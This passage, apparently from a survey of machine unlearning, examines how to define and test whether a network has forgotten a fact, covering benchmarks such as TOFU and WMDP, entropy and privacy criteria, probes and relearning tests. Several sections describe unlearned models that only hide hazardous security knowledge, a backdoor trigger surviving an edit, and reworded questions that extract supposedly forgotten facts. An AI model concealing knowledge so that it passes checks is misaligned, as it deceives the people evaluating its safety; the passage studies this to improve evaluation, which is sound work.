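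To remove the traces, the researchers train the unlearned network further and penalise it for recognising altered versions of the forgotten images. The target has to be the rate at which networks retrained without the forgotten images recognise these versions. That rate is above zero because learning from other pictures of cats also helps a network recognise a forgotten one.

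## Forgetting judged by answers

Most tests of unlearning in language models look only at what the network answers. On this behavioural definition, a network has forgotten a fact if it no longer gives that fact in reply to a stated set of questions. The tester chooses a set Q of questions, a rule for deciding whether a reply reveals r, and a limit α. The network has forgotten r over Q if, for every question q in Q,

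Pr[the reply to q reveals r] ≤ α

Outputs alone are enough to test this condition. Some of the scores below also need answer probabilities or a retrained reference.

### Which questions count

Many benchmarks replace "for every question" with an average, which is easier to satisfy. Suppose a network never reveals r when asked who Lena's grandmother is, whether the question names Lena or describes her, but reveals it 90 per cent of the time when asked whose grandmother Mira is. The average rate over the three questions is 30 per cent, while the worst-case rate is 90 per cent.

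*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses the worst case, counting a fact as forgotten only if a language model acting as judge finds it in none of the replies to questions about it. Each of 25 facts about a topic has a direct question, a reversed one, and an indirect one that leaves out the topic's name, such as a question about "the disaster of January 1986" instead of the Challenger. The unlearning method trains only on the direct and reversed questions.

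Whether a network appears to have forgotten a fact can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested 13 unlearning methods on two models. Some of their questions replaced the subject's usual name with an alias, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for Prince Charles. They found that the methods generally removed the exact expressions used in unlearning but left reworded or related versions intact. In the running example, a network might fail to answer a question about Mira but answer it correctly when the question calls her "Mimi".

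No finite set of questions covers every wording. If 40 questions drawn at random from a large pool produce no leak, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 7 per cent of the pool would produce one. That bound does not apply to questions that a person picks deliberately.

### Four outcomes behind a low score

A network can score badly on questions about r for different reasons. The table gives invented probabilities for four networks' answers to "Who is Lena's grandmother?"

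| Outcome | "I don't know" | Mira | Ada | Ruth | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong answer | 0% | 8% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Never learned r | 0% | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% |

If a tester records only the most probable reply, the refusing network, the wrong one and the one that never learned r all fail to name Mira, and the network at chance usually fails too. But if the tester rules out "I don't know" and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the refusing network names Mira 97 per cent of the time. The network that gives a wrong answer has learned something false about Ada, which is closer to editing than to forgetting.

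The last two rows are easy to confuse. A network that never learned r could still favor some names over others, because it may have learned that Ada is a common name in Lena's town or among women of the right age. If its training data included p and q, it might even rank Mira first.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) partly addresses this by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions. It repeats the questions in several formats, one of which reminds the model to choose that option if it isn't confident. This helps separate "I don't know" answers from guesses, but a model that knows the answer can also choose the fifth option.

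### TOFU and the retrained reference

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), released by Maini and colleagues in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark to compare a language model's answers with those of a network that never saw the forget set. It has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. The tester trains one copy of a model on all 200, then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The reference is another copy, trained only on the rest. Training it takes little computing because only the last stage of training is repeated.

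The comparison rests on the *truth ratio*, which Wang and colleagues give as follows:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded right answer | question)^(1/length)

The average runs over several wrong answers. Length is the number of tokens, and the exponent converts an answer's probability into a typical probability per token, so long answers are not penalized. If the typical token has a probability of 0.6 in "Lena's grandmother is Mira" and 0.15 in the wrong answers, the truth ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means that the network assigns right and wrong answers the same typical probability per token.

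Each network yields one ratio per question. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the two lists of ratios. For every cut-off, the test compares the shares of the two lists that fall below it, then takes the largest gap between those shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A forget quality near 1 therefore means the test detected hardly any difference between the lists, and a value near 0 means it detected a clear one.

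Failing to find a difference is weak evidence when there are few questions. With two authors and 40 questions, the gap can reach 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below the customary 5 per cent. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of 10 points is enough. The test also ignores which question each ratio belongs to, so if an unlearned network retained one fact and lost another that the reference can guess, the two differences could cancel.

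In the 2024 TOFU paper, Maini and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. Newer methods now score above 0.9, so the paper's original results are mainly of historical interest.

### MUSE and WMDP

MUSE, which Shi and colleagues published in the same year, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books to measure six properties. Three concern forgetting: whether the model can reproduce the text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. The other three are how useful the model remains, how well the method works on larger forget sets, and how well it works under repeated requests. Most of the eight methods in the original study reduced reproduction and correct answers to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage about what had been in the training data.

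The attacker's test can expose a method that suppresses the forgotten text too much. If the model assigns that text a far lower probability than comparable text it has never seen, the attacker can pick it out. If forgetting were judged by how few answers the model gets right, the same excess would count as success.

WMDP, published by Li and colleagues also in 2024, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. It has no retrained model for comparison. A method succeeds if accuracy falls towards 25 per cent, the rate for guessing among four options, while performance on other subjects stays about the same. The best method in the original study, RMU, lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on the security questions from 44 to 28 per cent.

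*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that multiple-choice questions may hide what a model writes freely, and even which option it prefers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned the security material. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, some models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to pick a letter from A to D. When the researchers removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers' full texts, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

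Those models had evidently lost some of their ability to pick the right letter but still favored the right answer. The result does not show how a network never trained on the material would have ranked the same answers, and some wrong options may look implausible even without knowledge of the material. Shone and Dunlap conclude, partly from evidence inside the models, that most of the methods appear to hide knowledge.

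### Uncertainty as a criterion

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, propose to judge forgetting by how uncertain the network is. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

H = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. With natural logarithms, H is 0 for a network that is certain, 0.69 for an even split between two answers and 1.61 for an even split among five. Their criterion is that, on a question about the target fact, the entropy should be about the same as for a model trained on all the data except that fact. They add that a well-behaved model without the information should be more likely to refuse than to give any particular answer.

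A method that teaches the model false alternatives would fail this criterion. It moves probability from Mira to Ada and a few others, so the entropy stays too low. Sun and colleagues call this *obfuscation*. They argue that the original connection survives and that a question that rules out the false alternatives can bring it back.

They compared two obfuscation methods, WHP+ and their own DF-MCQ, on Wikipedia facts about ten people. WHP+ trains the model on passages about other people with the target's name inserted. DF-MCQ generates multiple-choice questions about the target and trains the model to give every option the same probability, while keeping its answers about other people unchanged. These are the results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

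| Model | Refusals to open questions | Accuracy with five options | Entropy with five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 74% | 0.18 |
| After WHP+ | 9% | 37% | 1.10 |
| After DF-MCQ | 93% | 19% | 1.61 |

The results differed widely between people, which the averages do not show. After WHP+, accuracy was 18 per cent for one pair, while for another it had risen from 49 to 72 per cent. Yes-or-no questions can also mislead. The WHP+ model answered yes to every statement about the targets, true or false, so its perfect score on the true ones is not evidence that it retained the facts.

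DF-MCQ trains the model to reach maximum entropy on multiple-choice questions, and it did. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the strength of training until the model refused to write about the person, so its refusals are not independent evidence that the knowledge is gone. The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test because they differ from the training format. The model answered yes to 78 per cent of the true statements and to 58 and 66 per cent of two sets of false ones. It may still have been slightly more likely to answer yes when a statement was true, but with only 23 true statements the difference could be chance.

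More seriously, the tests do not measure what the criterion requires. The criterion calls for comparison with a model trained without the fact, but Sun and colleagues compared their models with an even split. A model trained on nothing about Wilhelm Wattenbach, one of the targets, would probably still assign a higher probability to a German birthplace because of his name. The system in the earlier example still gives r a probability of 90.5 per cent without the documents that state it. Its entropy is 0.31, less than half of the 0.69 for an even split, and there would be no reason for it to refuse to answer.

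Entropy also does not depend on which answer is most likely. A network that gives one of five names a probability of 96 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent has an entropy of 0.22, whether the most likely name is Mira or Ada. Matching the reference's entropy is therefore a weaker condition than matching its answers.

### Drawing out facts that pass the test

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out another weakness of the benchmarks, which is that their questions are fixed in advance, whereas someone who wants the information can adapt theirs. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft measured how much difference this makes. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the study to a wider audience.

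They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two leave the weights alone and add material to the model's input. Their forget quality was poor, falling to 0.006 or less with 20 authors to forget. The other four change the weights. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO make the target answers less probable, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. These three had forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 for every size of forget set. RMU, which redirects the model's internal activations on the forget set, scored between 0.466 and 0.765.

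The researchers then had a second language model rewrite each of the 40 questions about two authors in eight ways, some plain rewordings and others strategic. That model revised and retried the attempts that failed. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each of the 320 replies per method from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Successful attempts |
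|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

RMU has the highest rate and the lowest forget quality, so the mismatch is clearest in the other three methods. The difference between 0.919 and 0.765 is also smaller than it looks, because on 40 questions those scores correspond to largest gaps of 12.5 and 15 percentage points, one question apart.

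Strategy may explain less of the result than the contrast suggests. The most direct rewordings succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time, at least about as often as the average attempt. Forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, while the success rate is based on what the model writes, so the two could give conflicting results even if no one tried to trick the model. Gupta and colleagues do not report the unlearned models' success rate on the original questions, which would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of scoring.

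The most important missing figure is the success rate for a model that never trained on the two authors. That rate would not be zero, because some answers can be guessed. In the paper's leading example, a model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. The judge was also wrong on three of the ten replies that one annotator checked. It missed one correct disclosure and counted two false replies as successes, including one that named an architect and a journalist instead of a florist and a game developer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the related problem that tests often supply information to the model, which makes it hard to tell what information the model already contained.

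Other replies are unlikely to be guesses. One model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his style, and another correctly answered that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt. If the successes came mainly from easy guesses, the same questions should have leaked with every method, but the methods tended to leak on different questions, and the correlations between their scores were at most 0.29. The study therefore shows that some facts survived, but 72.8 per cent is not an estimate of how many.

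Translation had much less effect. When the researchers translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, without any strategy, 33 of 1,116 replies (about 3 per cent) passed a threshold for overlap with the correct answer. This measure differs from the one used for the English attempts. There is also no figure for the model before unlearning, so the low rate could reflect poor transfer between languages instead of forgetting. The comparison covers only one small model and two invented people, whereas facts about real people appear in more places and forms.

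### A twin with the same answers

Better questions would catch more failures of this kind, but no set of questions can establish that the information is gone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. Let f be the original network, which knows r, and let g be any network that passes the test, such as a retrained reference. Write h_f(x) and h_g(x) for the features that their last hidden layers compute from an input x, and W for the weights that turn g's features into its output. Now run both networks side by side and connect f's features to the output with weights of zero:

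g̃(x) = W·h_g(x) + 0·h_f(x) = g(x)

The twin g̃ gives the same output as g on every input, so any score that depends only on outputs is the same for both, including accuracy, forget quality, entropy and the success rate of strategic questions. This would hold even if the tester could ask every question and see exact probabilities. The twin also computes everything that f computed, so a probe that could read r from the original network's last hidden layer can read it from the twin.

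A cruder version needs no second network. An image classifier has one output unit for each category, and deleting the unit for "3" brings its accuracy on that digit to zero without changing any hidden layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared this deletion with 13 other methods on small image classifiers. Almost all of them, including the deletion, left the classifier recognising at most 0.6 per cent of images of the forgotten digit, so the output test could not rank the methods, though probes of the hidden layers could.

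The twin's logical counterpart is the earlier program that kept the grandmother rule in storage but declined every question containing the word.

The twin is artificial, since nobody trains a network by attaching a disconnected copy of an older one, but a single counterexample is enough to prove that outputs can't settle whether r is gone. The proposition doesn't establish how often real methods leave such a copy behind, though, and that affects how much evidence an output test provides. Suppose that half the networks from a certain method still hold r, that 60 per cent of those pass an output test, and that 95 per cent of the networks without r pass. A pass then raises the probability that r is gone from 50 to 61 per cent. But if the owner may have built a twin on purpose, the networks that hold r also pass 95 per cent of the time, and a pass leaves the probability at 50 per cent. The value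 of the test therefore depends on what the tester knows about how the network was made. The image classifiers are also some evidence that partial twins are common, since ordinary methods that edit only the last layers leave the earlier ones unchanged.

Whether the twin still knows r is also debatable. Herrmann and Levinstein require that a network use a belief in producing its output, and the twin's outputs don't depend on f's features. By that standard the twin has no belief about r, although it contains the information. Someone with access to the weights could restore the belief by changing the zeros, and further training might also restore it.

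For some purposes the twin is as good as a retrained network. If a company runs a model on its own computers and Mira's family wants only to keep strangers from learning from it who Lena's grandmother is, the company need only keep that fact out of the model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues would call this suppression, and Alkhatib and colleagues would prefer suppression with a guarantee to retraining without one. Suppression is enough as long as users see only outputs, the company does not train the model further, and the weights stay private. The relevant questions are then all those that users might type, including ones they revise after each failure, and 40 fixed questions about two authors are a small sample of these.

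## Absence of information about the fact inside the network

Keeping r out of a network's answers no longer protects r once the weights are published or stolen. A stricter definition of forgetting requires that the network carry no information about r, whatever anyone does with the weights. This requirement has several exact versions, which differ mainly in what they assume about the person examining the network.

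### Secrecy of a fact

Statistical agencies face a similar problem when they publish data from which nobody should be able to infer that a particular person has cancer. *Pufferfish*, by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, offers a general definition for such cases. Whoever applies it must first specify which pairs of statements an observer should be unable to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions over the possible datasets. Each distribution θ represents the background beliefs of one possible observer.

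In the running example, the pair is r and "not r". Let M be the whole procedure that turns the data into a finished network, including any unlearning. (Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, explicitly count trained models among the outputs that the definition covers.) M satisfies the definition at level ε if, for every network N that it might produce and every θ that leaves both r and "not r" possible,

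Pr[M(Data) = N | r, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = N | ¬r, θ]

and the same holds with r and "not r" exchanged. Imagine one world in which Mira is Lena's grandmother and another in which she isn't. A company in each world collects documents and trains a network on them. The definition requires the two companies to be almost equally likely to end up with any given network.

By Bayes' rule, seeing the network can then multiply or divide an observer's odds on r by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 1.105. An observer who starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach odds of 1.105 to 1, or about 52.5 per cent. One who starts at 90 per cent can reach 90.9 per cent. With ε = 3, the first observer could reach 95 per cent. In the earlier example, documents stating r were twenty times as likely to exist if r was true. If an observer can tell from the network whether it trained on such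 documents, the network can't satisfy the definition with ε below 3.0, the natural logarithm of twenty.

The formula resembles (ε, δ)-unlearning, but that definition compares networks trained with and without certain documents in the same world. A retrained network that learned p and q from other documents meets the unlearning standard exactly but fails the secrecy standard, because an observer who knows the rule can infer r from the network. Bai and colleagues describe the same gap in medical data. Deleting the record of a person with an infectious disease may do little to protect them if the records of relatives they infected remain. To remove every clue, the hospital might have to delete all the records, which would make the data useless.

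Secrecy also differs from ignorance. A network that confidently answers "Ada" reveals nothing about r if it would have answered "Ada" whoever the grandmother was. But if the unlearning method always teaches the network a false answer, "Ada" reveals that Ada is not the grandmother, and an observer who has narrowed the candidates to Ada and Mira can infer r.

A user can also protect only part of the fact. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, the user pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but leaves out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". The published data may then reveal that Bob is ill, but not which of the two diseases he has. Similarly, a company could allow its network to reveal that Lena's grandmother is either Mira or Ada, but not which.

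### Which background beliefs to allow

How much an observer can learn about r from a network depends on what the observer already believes. Suppose the network reveals only that Mira and Lena have the same surname. If an observer thinks that a grandmother and granddaughter share a surname 60 per cent of the time and two unrelated women 2 per cent of the time, that observer's odds on r rise thirtyfold, so ε must be at least 3.4. Another observer, who already knows that everyone on Mira's island has that surname, learns nothing.

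If the definition allowed for every possible set of beliefs, no useful network would satisfy it. Some imaginable observer believes that Lena lives in Lisbon if and only if Mira is her grandmother, and would therefore learn r from any network that reveals where Lena lives. For any other fact, one could construct an observer who links it to r in the same way. Kifer and Machanavajjhala therefore consider assumptions about observers' beliefs unavoidable, since a guarantee without any is hardly more useful than publishing nothing. But if the definition allows for only one set of beliefs, the guarantee may fail against anyone who believes something else. Kifer and Machanavajjhala leave the choice to an expert on the data, who has to include every reasonable observer.

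The definition excludes observers who are already certain of r. Someone who has found p and q in a public register and knows the rule gives "not r" a probability of zero, so their θ does not count. This settles a question that deep unlearning left open, because the company is responsible only for what its network adds to an observer's knowledge. But if the register contains only q, the network must not reveal p to someone who has read the register.

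The probabilities in the definition cannot be determined from a single trained network, because they depend on randomness in training and on which data might have existed. A tester would need many networks from each of the two worlds. If 5 per cent of the networks in one world have a certain feature, then with ε = 0.1, up to about 5.5 per cent may have it in the other. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 28,000 networks from each world.

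Even a tester who had the resources to do this would have to invent one of the worlds. If r is false and the rule holds, then p or q is false too, so the documents about Otto would also be different. They might name Ada as his mother, or give Lena another father. Contraction requires a choice among these same alternatives, and here θ has to assign a probability to each.

Bai and colleagues also found that secrecy can fail completely when a procedure runs twice. In their example, a curator publishes the real dataset next to a fake one in which the secret has the opposite truth value, always putting the dataset in which the secret is true first. If the fake comes from the distribution that the observer expects, the observer can't tell from the pair which dataset is real. But if the curator repeats this with a new fake, the real dataset is the one that appears in both pairs. Bai and colleagues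 acknowledge that no sensible curator would work this way, but the definition alone doesn't rule it out. They prove that the values of ε add up over several releases only if the procedure also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. A company that publishes a new version of its network every few months would therefore have to assess all the versions together.

### Total and usable information

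Mutual information measures secrecy on average. If R is whether r is true and N is the network, then

I(R; N) = H(R) − H(R | N)

where H(R) is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the network and H(R | N) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, an observer at 50 per cent has an uncertainty of one bit. If the network moves this observer to 90 per cent in half of all cases and to 10 per cent in the other half, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

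For a given observer, mutual information is zero exactly when ε can be zero. Otherwise, the two measures can rank procedures differently. Suppose an observer initially gives r a 50 per cent chance of being true. One training run in a thousand produces a network that states whether r is true, and the other runs reveal nothing. The mutual information is 0.001 bits, which is less than the 0.0018 bits that a procedure with ε = 0.1 can leak to the same observer. But no finite ε describes the first procedure, because a run that reveals the answer leaves the observer certain.

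Mutual information also counts information that nobody can extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. The messages have high mutual information with the plans, even if the people who intercept them can't read a word. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of readers, such as all linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If Z stands for the activations, the usable information is

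I_V(Z → R) = H_V(R) − H_V(R | Z)

where H_V(R | Z) is the average error, in bits, of the best reader in the family when it has the activations, and H_V(R) is the average error of the best one that has nothing to go on. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure becomes ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. It also points out that decrypting a text increases its usable information, whereas no amount of processing can increase mutual information.

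The two measures can give very different results, as a small example shows. Suppose a network represents the truth of a statement in two activations, a and b, and the four combinations below are equally common.

| a | b | Statement | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | True | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | True | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | False | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | False | −1 |

Together the two activations determine whether the statement is true, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But a and b each average zero for both true and false statements. The best linear probe can only answer "50 per cent" every time, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A probe that can multiply a by b gets the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear representation can contain much information but little that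 is usable. A later layer of the network may be able to multiply a by b, so a linear probe can miss information that the network uses.

Both measures need a quantity that varies, but r has only one truth value in any one network. Testers therefore use many statements of the same kind, some true and some false, and measure how well a reader can use the network's activations to tell which are true. A high score shows that the network has information about families in general, but not necessarily about Lena's.

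*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* also defines how much information the activations add for a reader who already has some other information. This could help separate a stored fact from an inferred one. If the reader already has all the network's information about who each person's mother and father are, any further information about grandmothers must come from elsewhere, such as a separately stored r.

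### Blocking every linear probe

A failed probe does not rule out that another probe would succeed. *Linear guardedness* is a condition on all linear probes. Activations are linearly guarded against a concept if no linear probe can predict it with a smaller average error than the best constant guess. For a yes-or-no concept and the usual measures of error, this holds exactly when the activations have the same average in the "yes" cases as in the "no" cases. The two activations in the table meet this condition without any editing.

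LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, edits a layer so that its activations become linearly guarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it as the smallest linear change that hides a concept from linear probes. A formula based on averages and correlations gives the edit directly, without a search for the best probe. The result also holds for untried linear probes, as long as later inputs resemble those used to compute the averages.

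The guarantee doesn't cover other ways of reading the activations. If the activations were those in the table, LEACE would leave them unchanged, and anyone could still classify the statements by multiplying a by b. Even a straight line can classify 75 per cent of the statements correctly by separating one of the four combinations from the other three. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the error in a probe's probabilities, not its share of correct answers.

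The guarantee also applies only at the edited layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied a related edit that removes the few directions in which the activations for forgotten and retained images differ most. They prove that a linear probe for telling the two groups apart can then explain at most t/(1 + t) of the variance, where t measures the remaining gap between the groups' averages. The limit is 20 per cent when t is 0.25 and zero when the gap is gone. In one small image classifier, a probe explained 1.4 per cent of the variance at the edited layer but 46 per cent one layer later. The computation between the two layers is nonlinear, so it can make information detectable by a linear probe that was not detectable before.

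A request to forget r might involve only a handful of documents, and small forget sets cause another difficulty. If the forgotten examples are drawn at random from the same data as the rest, the two groups differ only by chance, so there is no real difference to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the edit can then make the forgotten examples stand out if it removes at least as many directions as there are forgotten examples.

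LEACE is also a poor fit for a single fact, because it needs many labelled examples of the concept it hides. Someone could label pairs of people by whether the first is the second's grandmother and erase that distinction from a layer. But this would hide the whole relation from linear probes, which is more like forgetting the symbol "grandmother" than giving up r.

### Compressing the activations

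Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, make mutual information itself the aim of an unlearning method. They leave the network's weights alone and insert a small transformation after the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. If Z′ is the result and X_f an input from the forget set, they require

I(Z′; X_f) = 0

A second condition requires the transformation to preserve whatever the layer represents about the retain set. Both quantities are intractable to compute for high-dimensional data, so the method minimises upper bounds on them. In practice, it trains the transformation to leave the activations for retained examples unchanged and to move those for forgotten examples closer to the activations for random examples from the whole dataset. The paper reports more reliable forgetting with less computation than methods that change the weights.

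Taken literally, the condition is stricter than what retraining would achieve. If the activations carried no information about which forgotten input the network had received, the network would have to respond the same way to all of them. A network that had never seen a cat would still respond differently to a black cat on a sofa and a white cat in the snow. Almudévar and Ortega say that the aim is to match a retrained network, which is a different target from zero mutual information.

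Their practical version may also leave a trace. The average of all the activations is the point with the smallest average squared distance from them. If retained examples rarely have activations near that point, forgotten examples gathered there would be easy to identify. The layers before the transformation don't change, so a person with the weights can remove the transformation.

### What a probe should find

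Probes can also detect information that has no effect on what a network does, as in the twin network constructed earlier. A high probe score therefore does not show that the network uses that information.

A low score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that zero is the wrong target, because a network that never saw the forgotten data can still represent something that a probe picks up. In one of their backdoor experiments, they edited the last layer of a network to remove its response to a hidden trigger, then tested how strongly the features just before that layer still carried the trigger. The edited network scored 100 per cent, but a clean network that had never trained on the trigger scored 58 per cent on the same test. For a different trigger, the edited network scored 94 per cent and the clean network 1.5 per cent.

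They therefore train several networks without the forgotten data, each from a different random start, and use their range of scores as the target. Their measure, *ProbeGap*, is

ProbeGap = |s − s̄|

where s is the unlearned network's probe score at a given layer and s̄ is the retrained networks' average score at the same layer. A score well above the retrained range means that the method has hidden information instead of removing it. A score well below means that it has removed more than retraining would, which a tester can also detect. Since a method might hide information in a layer that nobody examines, they report the gap for every layer.

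Suppose the forget set covers many family relationships, and a probe trained on other families picks the right relative over a wrong one in 85 per cent of pairs in the unlearned network. In five retrained networks, the rate is 60 to 66 per cent, with an average of 63, which is better than guessing because surnames and ages offer some clues. The ProbeGap is then 22 percentage points. An unlearned network that scored 50 per cent, the rate for guessing, would also miss the target because it would be 13 points below the retrained average.

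Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the measure to the small image classifiers that had to forget the digit 3. In networks treated with gradient ascent and similar training methods, a new output layer could learn to recognise the digit better than it could in the retrained networks. Edits that remove directions pushed scores below the retrained range. None of the approximate methods stayed within that range on every probe.

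ProbeGap requires retrained networks, and few people can afford to retrain a large language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only image models. ProbeGap results also cover only the kinds of probe that the tester used.

### Evidence from individual neurons

A tester without a retrained network can still intervene inside the unlearned one to see whether the answers return. Shone and Dunlap did this with the unlearned models mentioned earlier, most of which still tended to favor the right answers to security questions from WMDP. The interventions help establish whether those models still contained the answers or only ranked the more plausible answers first.

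The researchers worked with neurons, the network's individual computing units. A neuron responds to certain inputs and adds a fixed pattern, at varying strength, to the signal that later layers receive. According to 新智元, some unlearning methods appeared to disrupt the model's processing whenever the text was about computer security. With others, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be suppressed in later ones. In some models, restoring a tiny share of the neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again.

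This alone does not quite prove that the answers had survived, because the restored settings came from the original model and might have brought some information with them. Another intervention mostly avoids this problem by cancelling a shift that some methods had caused, in a common direction, in the activations for security questions. This restored many correct answers. A single shift could hardly contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that information must still have been in the network.

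The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. 新智元 reports that 15 of 18 test facts required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. After the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the answer but still had enough related information to make a plausible guess, just as a network that had lost r might name another woman of the right age from Lena's town.

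Facts also share neurons. In one Llama model, the same neuron adds "John" for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off to remove the first fact could therefore also weaken the second. A neuron that adds "Mira" might similarly do so for every question whose answer is "Mira", including the one about Otto's mother.

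## Forgetting judged by how hard the fact is to recover

A tester who can change a network's weights can train it a little further and see whether r comes back, without finding out where the network stores r. A definition based on this test makes forgetting relative to effort. A network has forgotten r at effort level b if no permitted procedure that uses at most b effort recovers r faster than it would from a network that never had r.

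### Savings in relearning

The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, with himself as the only subject. In 1885 he introduced a measure called savings. If a list takes time L to learn at first and time Lₜ to relearn after a delay t, then

savings = (L − Lₜ) / L

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn a day later, a saving of 20 per cent. Someone who can no longer recite a list may still relearn it faster than a new one, so savings can reveal memory that a recall test misses.

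Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings do not depend on how well the person originally knew the list, if memory grows in proportion to study time. Ebbinghaus's own data fit this assumption. A set of lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn from nothing, 863 seconds if he had gone through it 32 times the day before, and 454 seconds if he had gone through it 64 times, so twice the study saved about twice the time. Without proportional learning, a saving of 40 per cent need not mean twice as much memory as one of 20 per cent. Neural networks often improve quickly at first and then slowly, so their savings are better for ranking how much remains than for measuring it.

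Another difficulty is that people get better at memorising syllables with practice. This improvement would look like savings, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began. A language model that has finished training is likewise a better learner than it was when it was first trained on r. The time it first took to learn r is therefore a poor baseline, even if someone could work it out.

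### A budget and a comparison network

The better baseline is another network with the same training that never had r. Let U be the unlearned network, G the comparison network, and R(N, π) the probability that a network N gives r after a recovery procedure π. Then U has forgotten r at budget b, within a tolerance α, if for every permitted procedure π that costs at most b,

R(U, π) ≤ R(G, π) + α

The cost may count training steps, examples or money. With a budget of zero, the condition only compares the two networks' present answers.

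Suppose the procedure is to train on a document that states r, and after five steps U answers "Mira" 80 per cent of the time. This alone is weak evidence that U had kept r, because the document supplies the answer. If G reaches only 20 per cent after the same five steps, U probably kept something. If G also reaches 80 per cent, the fact was easy to learn. The comparison with G is also needed when a network can guess or infer the fact. If both networks still have p and q, training them on questions about other people's grandmothers may prompt both to work out Lena's.

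Any unlearning method with small ε and δ passes at every budget, because the set of networks from which a given procedure recovers r is one of the sets E that the (ε, δ) guarantee covers.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) states a very similar condition: further training should not raise an unlearned network's accuracy on the forget set above that of a retrained network given the same training. The researchers tested this on small image classifiers, which take little computing to retrain. After unlearning a set of unusual aeroplane pictures, many networks recognised about half of them, as did the retrained network. Further training on the retain set alone then raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures to nearly 100 per cent in the unlearned networks, but left it at 50 per cent in the retrained one. With typical pictures, unlearned and retrained networks behaved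 alike, because a network can recognise an ordinary aeroplane without having seen that picture.

### Some forgotten facts bring back others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) test a large language model without retraining one for comparison. They take a set of facts that the model should have lost, none of which helps in guessing the others, and split it at random into T and V. They then train the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any accuracy above chance must come from information still in the weights.

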